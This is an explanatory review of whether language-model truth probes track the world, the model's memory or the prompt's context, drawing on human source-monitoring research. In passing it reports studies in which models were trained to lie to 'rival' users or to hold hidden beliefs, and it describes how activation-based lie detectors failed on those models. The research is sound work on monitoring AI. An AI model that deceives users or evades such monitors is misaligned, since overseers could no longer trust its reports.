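# Does a truth probe track the world, the model's memory, or the supplied context?

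## What a truth probe is and what it could be reading

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to score how likely a statement is to be true. A language model, which is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, computes long lists of numbers as it processes a sentence. Since 2022, researchers have shown that a simple rule applied to those numbers can sort true sentences from false ones well above chance. Because the score comes from inside the model and not from what it writes, researchers hope to use probes to catch errors, flattery and deception. Whether that works depends on whether the score follows the facts, the information the model stored during training, or the text in the current prompt. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for a human version of this problem, how people judge where a belief came from.

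A researcher could test a truth probe on a model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. The model reads a document that names Sydney as the capital, followed by the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the probe scores that sentence. A probe that tracks the world should return a low score, because the sentence is false. A probe that tracks the model's memory should also return a low score, because the model's stored answer is Canberra. A probe that tracks the context should return a high score, because the sentence repeats the document.

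A low score in this case would be evidence that the probe doesn't track the context, but it could still be tracking either the world or the model's memory. To distinguish those two, an experimenter needs a model that has stored the wrong answer. The table shows the score each kind of probe should give "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

| Model's stored answer | Document says | World-tracking probe | Memory-tracking probe | Context-tracking probe |
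|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (no document) | low | low | no basis for a score |
| Canberra | Sydney | low | low | high |
| Sydney | (no document) | low | high | no basis for a score |
| Sydney | Canberra | low | high | low |

A sentence is either true or false by each standard, so at least two of the three standards must agree on it. An experiment therefore needs sentences with at least two different kinds of conflict to separate all three. Real probes may also blend the standards, which would produce intermediate scores.

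### From a sentence to a list of numbers

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell probed in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) each have 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the path through the layers as a stream, in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it.

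next vector = current vector + what the layer computed

This running vector is the residual stream, and its values for a particular input are the model's activations.

Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate this with "The earth is round". The vector at "The" contains nothing about roundness, while the vector at "round" can include information from every word before it. Most probes therefore read the vector at the last token of a statement or at the full stop after it. In the Canberra case, the vector at the full stop can hold both information from the trained weights and information that attention carried over from the document. The probe receives this vector without the prompt.

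Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested where in the stream the relevant information is. They gave Meta's Llama-2-13B a prompt that ended with the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and saved the activations. Then they ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto" and substituted the saved activations one position at a time to see whether this shifted the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE. Activations over the end of the statement and its punctuation were among those that did. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probing accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model tested.

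Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a model trained to predict the next word might compute something like truth because it helps predict what follows. For example, a correction is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true statement. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed this happening in a one-layer model trained on text where true statements tend to appear beside other true statements, and false beside false. The model first memorised individual facts, and only later came to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. If large models acquire the signal in the same way, they have it because it helps predict the surrounding text, which is some reason to expect that text to influence it.

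### Fitting the probe

The experimenter collects statements with known labels (y = 1 for true, y = 0 for false), runs each through the model, and saves the activation vector x at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds the products up, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The list of weights θ is the truth direction, and b is an offset. Three methods of choosing θ recur in the literature.

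Logistic regression searches for the θ and b that make the labels most probable. It minimises the sum, over all the training statements, of

−[ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ]

The difference of means needs no search. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and draws the arrow from the second to the first:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The two methods can find different directions even when both classify every statement correctly. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with two true statements at (3, 1) and (1, −1) and two false ones at (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the difference of means is (4, 0), and the four statements score 12, 4, −4 and −12. Logistic regression, if it runs for long enough, converges to the direction (1, −1), along which both true statements score 2 and both false ones score −2. The two directions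 are 45 degrees apart because the points within each class also vary along the diagonal (1, 1), perhaps due to a second property such as topic, and logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel out that variation.

Marks and Tegmark used a picture like this to argue that the difference of means is a better guess at the model's own direction than logistic regression. To test this, they fitted both probes to statements about cities and their negations, then added each probe's direction to Llama-2-13B's activations while it classified false statements about Spanish words. The difference-of-means direction moved the model's outputs 85% of the way to those it gives for true statements, while the logistic-regression direction moved them 33% of the way. Both probes had classified such statements about equally well, so high accuracy does not show that a probe has found the quantity the model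 uses.

The third method does without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which starts from pairs of opposite answers: "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". From every "Yes" activation they subtract the average "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply read off the last word. They then choose θ and b to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

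[ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two members of a pair. The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities do not add up to 1. The second penalises fence-sitting. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 pays 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that answers 0.5 to everything pays 0 + 0.25. Nothing in the formula fixes which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the better one, so a CCS accuracy can never fall below 50%.

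### Reading an AUROC

Many of the results on truth probes come as an AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

- "The capital of France is Paris" (true): 0.9
- "The capital of Australia is Sydney" (false): 0.7
- "The capital of Australia is Canberra" (true): 0.6
- "The capital of France is Lyon" (false): 0.2

The probe correctly ranks three of the four possible pairings of a true statement with a false one. It gets Canberra and Sydney wrong, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order.

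If a new prompt format raises all of a probe's scores by the same amount, AUROC does not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, but accuracy at a fixed cut-off can fall sharply. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports this kind of shift in a probe fitted to plain text. When the statements came in chat format, the probe's direction stayed the same but its offset changed.

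Any fitted classifier may create the pattern it appears to detect. To check for this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B with its trained weights and with random weights. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights. The separation between true and false statements therefore comes from the model's training, but this result doesn't show which property the probes detect.

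### World, memory and context as things to measure

"World" here means a reference label, which is the answer given by an atlas, a database or a careful annotator. Labels can be wrong or debatable. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann found "Humans have five senses" among the scientific facts in one widely used dataset. They point out that a probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only where the labelling is correct.

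"Memory" means the model's answer when the prompt holds only the question. A probe on the model's activations can disagree with that answer. Li and colleagues, working with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, found a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of a probe and the accuracy of the model's own answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the example of a model that puts 70% on "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe rates "yes" as 90% likely to be wrong. They found little support, in the two older models they studied, for the explanation that the model has the right answer stored and outputs another. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure, and confident contradictions were common on only one of their three datasets.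 A question is therefore a good test of memory when the model gives the same answer, with high probability, under several wordings.

"Context" means the claims in the prompt, whether they come from a document, a retrieved passage, a user or an earlier turn of the conversation. By this standard, a statement counts as true if the prompt supports it.

Much of the literature says "belief" where this report says "memory". Azaria and Mitchell write of what a model "believes", in quotation marks, and Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, call their classifiers belief probes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a stricter standard for using the word. An internal representation should be accurate on questions where the model can be expected to have the right answer. It should be coherent, so that a paraphrase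 gets the same verdict and a negation gets the opposite one. It should work in the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. A single answer of "Canberra" to a prompt that supplies no context is little evidence that a model meets this standard, because the same model might still rate "Australia's seat of government is in Sydney" as likely.

Use is the hardest of these conditions for a probe to meet. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who predicts share prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions depend on what the uncle says, but they aren't what he believes. A probe can likewise make accurate predictions from a model's activations without reading what the model believes. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe on Gemma-9B recovered a true-or-false fact with an AUROC of 1.000. But adding the probe's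 direction to the activations of a version of the model trained by reward made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful.

### The first truth probes

The early papers made strong claims. Burns and colleagues presented CCS as a way to find what a model knows as distinct from what it outputs. Across ten datasets it averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network (not a linear probe) on 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, animals and similar topics. They always tested it on a topic left out of training, and average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% depending on the model. Li and colleagues probed individual attention components rather than the whole residual stream. The best probe classified TruthfulQA answers with 83.3% accuracy, and shifting activations along such directions raised the Alpaca model's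 share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Marks and Tegmark reported that in larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons such as "x is larger than y" scored above 95% on the meanings of Spanish words. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements along a line.

Levinstein and Herrmann soon challenged Azaria and Mitchell's probe by rebuilding it on a larger model and testing it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from about 82% to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. Bao and colleagues later attributed such failures to weak models rather than weak probes. In their tests, probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on the negated versions in all six topics with Llama-2-7B but passed in all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5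 as a pass, which is a lenient threshold.

Nearly all of this work used single sentences with no text before them. Azaria and Mitchell decided against using FEVER, a large collection of claims paired with passages, because its claims are not clearly true or false without the passage. Marks and Tegmark wanted statements so simple that the model was very likely to get them right, and they left out introductory examples when recording activations to avoid priming the model to think about truth. These choices gave clean labels, but they also meant that the model's memory almost always matched the world and that there was no context that could conflict with either.

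Burns and colleagues are a partial exception. Several of their tasks put a text in the prompt, such as a film review whose sentiment the model must classify, so the answer has to come from the context. Their average accuracy therefore reflects both stored knowledge and reading comprehension, and as Schouten and colleagues note, they did not examine the effect of context in detail. They did test one kind of misleading prompt, a prefix of wrongly answered questions. It cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS barely changed (82.1% without the prefix, 83.8% with it). The unfamiliar format, rather than the falsehoods, may have caused UnifiedQA's drop, because Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix of correct answers affected the model in much the same way. The result therefore may not show that CCS ignores false context.

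Tests in 2026 have moved beyond isolated sentences, and the probes have done worse. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer as characters with false convictions, such as a conspiracy theorist, and found that many of the eight published probes they tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that their written reasoning revealed. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

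## How people judge where a belief came from

As with a truth probe's output, a person's confidence in a belief doesn't show where the belief came from. Someone who is sure that the front door is locked may remember turning the key, or may only remember meaning to. Psychologists have studied such confusions since the 1970s. Because they could not observe memories directly, they had to design tests that used only a witness's answers to determine whether misleading information had damaged what the witness knew or only changed what the witness said. The same question comes up when a language model reads a false document and repeats it.

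### Inferring a source from the quality of a memory

In *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson and Raye (1981) use the title phrase to mean deciding whether a memory comes from perception or imagination. They propose that people infer a memory's origin from its qualities, because memories have no label that records it. Memories of perceived events usually have more sensory detail and sense of time and place, while memories of imagined events usually have more traces of what they call cognitive operations, the mental effort of making something up. If this is right, people should mistake an imagined thing for a real one most often when imagining it took little effort.

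One experiment tested this by showing people simple shapes, some whole and some as halves. People find it easier to imagine the missing half when a shape is symmetrical about a vertical axis than about a horizontal one. Those who imagined completing the vertically symmetrical halves later had more trouble than a control group remembering which shapes they had seen whole. Imagining made no difference for horizontally symmetrical shapes.

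*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the idea to origins of every kind, such as which friend told a story or whether a detail came from a film or a newspaper. A person who remembers the sound of a news report but no pictures may conclude it was on the radio. The framework also covers cryptomnesia, in which people mistake someone else's idea for a new one of their own. A simpler theory is that people store the source along with the memory and the link between them fades. According to the University of Bristol's *The suggestibility effect*, the fading theory predicts more errors as time passes, while the source-monitoring framework predicts more errors when the sources are hard to tell apart.

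Like a memory, the vector that a truth probe reads has no entry reserved for recording whether "Canberra" came from the trained weights or from a document. If the origin can be recovered at all, it has to be inferred from other differences between the two cases.

### Loftus's misinformation experiments

The best-known evidence that people confuse sources comes from eyewitness research. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides of a car accident. About half of the students saw a red Datsun at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign, or at the yield sign for half of them. After 20 minutes spent on an unrelated story, they saw two nearly identical slides, one with each sign,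 and chose the one they had seen before. Of the students whose question had mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

The students might have remembered the sign correctly and gone along with the questionnaire to be helpful. To check, Loftus and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 people and then told them that the questionnaire might have assumed the wrong sign. Each person could now report having seen one sign and read about another. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen wrongly, only two (12%) gave the correct account. This counts against deliberate compliance, although the group is small and its members had committed to a wrong answer a few minutes earlier.

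The timing of the misinformation mattered too. In a third experiment, with 648 students, 46% of misled students chose correctly if they answered the questionnaire straight after the slides, but only 31.5% did if they answered it just before the test. Students who received the misinformation late were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

These results don't show what happened to the original memory. A fourth experiment established that many people had formed one. Participants were asked no misleading question, and more than half drew or named the correct sign when given a sketch of the junction with the car marked on it. But Loftus and colleagues conceded that they could not tell whether the misinformation had altered that memory or had created a second one that competed with it. Failing to recover the original memory would not prove that it was gone, because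 a cue that the experimenter had not yet tried might still bring it back.

### The dispute over overwriting

McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, argued that the results could occur without any change to the memory. Some witnesses never notice the sign, or forget it, and have to guess. Without misinformation, about half of those guesses are right. A witness who has just read about a yield sign will tend to guess "yield", so misled witnesses score lower as a group even if the misinformation changed nobody's memory.

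The last of the 1978 experiments can be used to check whether this explanation is large enough. Eighty people saw slides containing details such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree, and some then read a description that mentioned a shovel there instead. They chose the right slide 70.8% of the time without misinformation and 55.3% of the time with it. Suppose that a share r of people remember the object and the rest guess at even odds:

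r + (1 − r)/2 = 0.708, so r = 0.416

If misinformation leaves all those memories alone, 41.6% of misled people still answer correctly from memory. The other 58.4% have to supply the remaining 13.7 percentage points, which they do if they guess correctly 23% of the time:

0.416 + 0.584 × 0.235 = 0.553

The whole effect therefore appears if people who do not remember the object pick the suggested one about three times in four.

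McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test removes the suggested object from the choices. Someone who saw skis and read about a shovel would choose between skis and something new, such as a rake. Reading about the shovel no longer favours either answer, so misled people should do worse than everyone else only if the misinformation has erased some of their original memories. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no effect on this test and concluded that misinformation does not impair the original memory.

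Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that this was plausible but questioned whether the test was adequate to establish it. With the figures above, if misinformation erased the memory of one in five of the people who had one, the share who remember would fall from 41.6% to 33.3%. But those who had forgotten would still guess correctly half the time, so the score would fall only from 70.8% to 66.6%. An experiment needs many participants to detect a difference of four points. The modified test is good evidence that misinformation doesn't erase most memories, but it could easily miss a smaller amount of damage.

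### Asking where instead of whether

Lindsay and Johnson (1989), in *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source*, varied the question rather than the answer choices. Some participants answered yes or no to whether an item had been in the original picture. Others said where each item had come from, with options that included the picture and the text. According to Nuest's (1993) summary in *And That's the Way It Was?*, offering source options removed the misinformation effect. Nuest also noted as a limitation that the misleading text came immediately after the event, whereas real witnesses may testify years later.

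*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people. Each person looked at a picture, described it in writing, read an accurate or misleading text about it, and described it again. On a surprise yes-or-no test, the misled group said more often than the other group that items from the misleading text had been in the picture, but they did not do so on a test that asked where each item came from.

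Many of these people must have kept some information about where the items came from, since the source question could not have supplied it. When asked a yes-or-no question, they could answer from a general sense that the item was familiar. This seems to conflict with the Loftus debriefing, where a source question helped only two of 17 people, but that debriefing followed a forced choice and included only people who had already chosen wrongly. The later studies asked about source from the start.

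*Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (Begg, Anas and Farinacci, 1992) separated the same two influences on judgements of truth, familiarity with a statement and memory of its source. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before. The experimenters attributed statements to sources that participants knew to be either truthful or untruthful, and later asked how true the statements were. Familiarity raises the rating in both cases, while remembering the source should raise it if the source was truthful and lower it if not. Participants still rated statements from untruthful sources as truer than new ones, unless the sources were especially memorable. Familiarity raised the ratings involuntarily, and only memory of the source could cancel the effect.

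A truth probe is closer to the yes-or-no test, because its single score does not separate stored knowledge from context. A source probe is a classifier trained to tell whether an answer came from memory or from context, so it corresponds to Lindsay and Johnson's question.

### Separating memory from guessing

Even a test of source can mislead, because a person who has no idea where an item came from will still give an answer. Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, offered a way to estimate how much of the result is guessing. Participants study items from two sources and then label each test item as coming from one source, from the other, or as new. The model treats each answer as the end of a branching path, as Moshagen (2010) sets out. For a witness who saw some items and read about others, the branches depend on five probabilities:

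- D, that the witness detects that an old item is old
- d, that the witness identifies the source of a detected item
- a, that the witness guesses "seen" for a detected item whose source is unclear
- b, that the witness guesses "old" for an undetected item
- g, that the witness then guesses "seen" for that item

Multiplying along each path and adding up the paths that end in the same answer gives the chance of that answer. If D and d are the same for both sources,

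P("seen" for a seen item) = Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

P("seen" for a read item) = D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

The second line gives the error that matters in eyewitness research, where the witness read about the item but reports having seen it. The table gives this error for three imaginary witnesses. All three have D = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and each uses the same guessing rate for detected and undetected items, so a = g.

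| Witness | d | a and g | Read items called "seen" | Seen items called "seen" | New items called "seen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 0.6 | 26.4% | 66.4% | 12% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.9 | 39.6% | 79.6% | 18% |
| Carla | 0.225 | 0.6 | 39.6% | 57.6% | 12% |

Ben and Carla make the error equally often, but for different reasons. Ben remembers sources as well as Anna does but prefers to answer "seen" when unsure. Carla has less than half of Anna's ability to identify a source. An experimenter who looked only at read items could not tell Ben from Carla.

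We can work backwards from the other columns. New items have no source to remember, so answers to them are pure guesses. Ben calls 20% of new items old, which gives b = 0.2, and 18 of those 20 percentage points are "seen" answers, which gives g = 0.9. He calls 16% of studied items new (not shown in the table), and since (1 − D)(1 − b) = 0.16, D must be 0.8. Subtracting the second formula from the first cancels every guessing term and leaves Dd. For Ben this is 0.796 − 0.396 = 0.40, so d = 0.5. For Carla it is 0.576 − 0.396 = 0.18, so d = 0.225.

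These estimates depend on assumptions. With a separate D and d for each source, the model has seven unknown parameters, but three kinds of item with three possible answers give only six independent proportions. As Moshagen notes, data cannot determine all the parameters of a model that has more free parameters than independent categories. The experimenter therefore has to assume that some parameters are equal, as the example does. The model also treats memory as all or nothing, so a witness either identifies the source or guesses.

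A probe can go wrong in the same ways. If a long document raises its scores for all statements, true or false, the error resembles Ben's preference for "seen", and a new cut-off would correct it. If the document makes true and false statements harder to tell apart, the error resembles Carla's loss, and changing the cut-off won't help. Statements that the document doesn't mention correspond to the new items, because they show how far the scores move without relevant context.

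### Three hypotheses about a misled model

Three explanations for a wrong answer remain in the eyewitness dispute, and each has a counterpart in a language model. Suppose the model in the Canberra example reads the document naming Sydney and then answers "Sydney".

| Hypothesis | In a misled witness | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The yield sign has replaced the stop sign in memory | While the document is in the prompt, the activations no longer contain the stored answer |
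| Coexistence | The witness has a memory of each sign, and they compete | The activations contain both answers, and Sydney wins |
| Response change | The witness still takes it to have been a stop sign but answers "yield" | The model still treats Canberra as the true answer but outputs Sydney |

Overwriting must mean something milder for the model than for the witness. Reading a prompt does not change the model's trained weights, so if we delete the document and ask the question again, the model goes back to answering Canberra. The document might still overwrite the activations computed for that prompt, and a probe can read only those activations.

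A truth probe's score alone can't decide between the hypotheses. If the probe gives "The capital of Australia is Sydney" a high score, the document may have overwritten the stored answer, or both answers may be present and the probe may be reading the one from the context. If it gives a low score, the model may have changed only its response, or both answers may be present and the probe may be reading the one from memory. An experimenter also has to look for Canberra separately, for example with a second classifier trained to recover the stored answer. Finding it would rule out overwriting, but failing to find it would prove much less because, as Loftus and colleagues argued in 1978, another method might still succeed. Researchers have run such searches inside models, and much of their evidence is about whether the two answers coexist.

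### Giving language models the human test

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted the psychologists' task for six models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Meta's Llama family. On some trials the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. On others it received only the first word and had to make up the second. It then had to label the second word as external (supplied by the user) or internal (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. The word pairs came from an earlier study of people, who tended to mistake words they had imagined for words they had seen.

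In the first experiment, the question about a word's source came in the same trial as the word. Every model correctly identified all of its own words. Results for supplied words varied, partly because models often failed to copy them. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma miscopied the word on 63.2% of these trials when it did the whole task in one reply. A model that writes a different word from the one supplied has, in a sense, generated its own word, so the question about source no longer has a clear answer. Splitting the task over several turns cut Gemma's copying errors to 10.4%, but its source judgements got worse. Even when it had copied the word correctly, it named the right source only 53.5% of the time.

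The second experiment was closer to the human procedure. The models worked through a block of 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about where each word had come from. Without feedback, they were right about 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of their own. Ranjan and colleagues say the source-monitoring framework predicts this reversal, because perceived items should provide richer detail to judge from after a delay.

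Guessing with a preference for one answer, like Ben's, is a simpler explanation for most of the models' apparent advantage on supplied words. There were only two possible answers, so models that correctly identified 38.5% of their own words called the other 61.5% external. They called 76.3% of supplied words external, a difference of only about 15 percentage points. Ranjan and colleagues' own measure of discrimination, d′, supports this explanation. It is zero when a model cannot tell the sources apart, whatever its preference, and without feedback it was close to zero for most of the models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was the clear exception, at 2.01 in the shorter version and 1.62 in the longer one.

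Telling the models after each answer whether they had been right almost removed the preference. Accuracy became 56.5% for supplied words and 56.7% for their own. But they still answered "external" only about 13 percentage points more often for supplied words than for their own, so on average they had become less biased without getting better at telling the sources apart. Results varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 improved to a d′ of 2.28 in the shorter version, but its confidence was now usually higher when it was wrong. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma fell to −0.95, which means it had learned to give the wrong label fairly consistently. Across all the models in this experiment, confidence did not predict whether they had judged the source correctly.

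Systems that store notes for AI agents between sessions have a similar weakness. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) found that most of the systems they tested did worse on questions about where a fact came from than on questions about its current value.

The comparison with people has an important limit, because a model can reread its prompt but a witness cannot go back and look at the accident. In the first word-pair experiment, as Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge, the word that the model had generated was still in its prompt when it was questioned, so it could get a perfect score just by looking the word up. In the second, a model that had the whole conversation in its prompt could in principle have looked up every answer too, and its errors would be failures of search, not memory. The experimenters used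 the software's default limit on how much text the models could read. If that limit cut off the earliest turns, the models could only guess about them.

"Internal" and "external" also mean something different here from memory and context. A word the model made up ten turns ago and a word the user supplied are both part of its current prompt. The experiment tests whether a model can tell two parts of its context apart, not whether it can tell an answer stored in its weights from one it has just read. A model could do well on the word pairs and still be unable to report that "Sydney" came from the document and "Canberra" from training.

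People judging where a belief came from resemble the probe more than the model. A probe receives activations but not the prompt, so, like a witness, it has to rely on whatever traces the source has left.

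## Why a probe's training examples do not settle what it reads

A probe can learn to rely on memory over context, or the reverse, only if the two disagree in some of its training examples. In the usual training sets they almost never do. A statement can be true or false by each of three standards (the world, the model's memory and the context), which makes eight combinations. In the table, "Canberra" stands for the statement "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and "Sydney" stands for "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

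| Row | Statement | Stored answer | Document says | World | Memory | Context | In ordinary training sets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | true | true | true | yes |
| 2 | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | true | true | false | no |
| 3 | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | true | false | true | no |
| 4 | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | true | false | false | no |
| 5 | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | false | true | true | no |
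| 6 | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra | false | true | false | no |
| 7 | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | false | false | true | no |
| 8 | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | false | false | false | yes |

Most truth probes are trained on examples from rows 1 and 8, usually without the document. Schouten and colleagues trained some probes without context and others with supporting premises. The premises for their science questions were true, so the training examples with premises also fall in rows 1 and 8 wherever the model knows the answer.

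On these two rows, the world, memory and context columns are identical. Logistic regression and the difference of means use only the activations and the labels, so training on world, memory or context labels produces the same probe. Testing it on new statements from the same two rows can't show which of the three it tracks, even if the statements are about a new topic.

What the probe does on the other six rows depends on the activations. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the model's memory supports the statement and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is 2 if the document supports it and −2 if it doesn't. The average is (1, 2) for row 1 and (−1, −2) for row 8, so the probe's direction, the difference of means, is (2, 4). In row 2, memory supports the statement and the document contradicts it. The activation is (1, −2) and the score is 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe follows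 the document. If the memory signal were stronger instead, with row 1 at (2, 1) and row 8 at (−2, −1), the direction would be (4, 2). Row 2 would then be (2, −1) and score 8 − 2 = 6, so the probe would follow memory. Both probes are trained with the same labels and classify every training statement correctly.

### Two scores that always sum to one

Conflict items, such as those in rows 2 and 7, can separate the two readings. On these items every statement that memory supports is one that the context contradicts, and the reverse. Let s⁺ be the probe's score for a random statement that memory supports, and s⁻ its score for a random statement that memory contradicts. Counting a tie as half,

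AUROC against memory = P(s⁺ > s⁻)

AUROC against context = P(s⁻ > s⁺) = 1 − AUROC against memory

Four items are enough to check this.

| Statement | Document says | Memory | Context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | Sydney | true | false | 0.3 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | Sydney | false | true | 0.9 |
| The capital of France is Paris | Lyon | true | false | 0.7 |
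| The capital of France is Lyon | Lyon | false | true | 0.5 |

There are four ways to pair a statement that memory supports with one that it contradicts. The memory-supported statement scores higher in only one pair, Paris and Lyon, so the AUROC is 0.25 with labels from memory and 0.75 with labels from context. Both numbers describe the same finding, so an experimenter who reports one adds nothing by reporting the other. A very low AUROC with memory labels may only mean that the probe follows the document.

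The identity holds only if every test item is a conflict between two answers. A statement that Melbourne is the capital is false by both standards. A test set that also includes rows 1 and 8 can produce a high AUROC against both memory and context.

### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu of the University of Waterloo makes the same argument about truth and the answer the task prescribes. Each trial of Jayabahu's game begins with a system prompt that gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The prescribed answer is the true value for an ally and the opposite value for a rival. The model answers with a letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial. The table shows the labels for a trial in which the flag is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1.

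| Label | Meaning | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | the flag's value | 1 | 1 |
| action | the prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| token | whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| emitted | the model's answer, decoded | depends on the model | depends on the model |

Truth and action are equal on every ally trial, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. On every rival trial they are opposites. Suppose an experimenter fits a probe on ally trials and scores it on rival trials. If truth/ally is its AUROC against the truth and action/ally is its AUROC against the prescribed answer, then

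action/ally = 1 − truth/ally

Jayabahu checked this identity at 751 combinations of model and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. The identity follows from the labels, so the check confirms that the software works.

In the main test, training rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it gave a false answer on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average truth AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the flag's true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

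The ally-fitted probe also ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers. In the run that Jayabahu describes in most detail, it started to fail at layer 26 of 42, and its ranking was completely reversed by layer 29. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same task didn't show the reversal. It learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, and its ally-fitted probe scored 0.815. Both outcomes are consistent with the training labels. Jayabahu cites two earlier reports of deception probes scoring about 0.37 but doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused those failures.

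Labels can also overlap without being identical. Some deception probes learn from pairs of instructions, one asking for honesty and the other for deception, and use the instruction as the label. If the model lies at rate h under the honest instruction and at rate d under the deceptive one, and each instruction covers half the trials, then "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree on a share

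½[(1 − h) + d]

of the trials on which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. Jayabahu measured h = 0.118 and d = 0.688 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the labels agreed on about 78% of trials and an experimenter could use the rest to tell them apart. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, which left no such trials.

### Refitting the probe for each prompt

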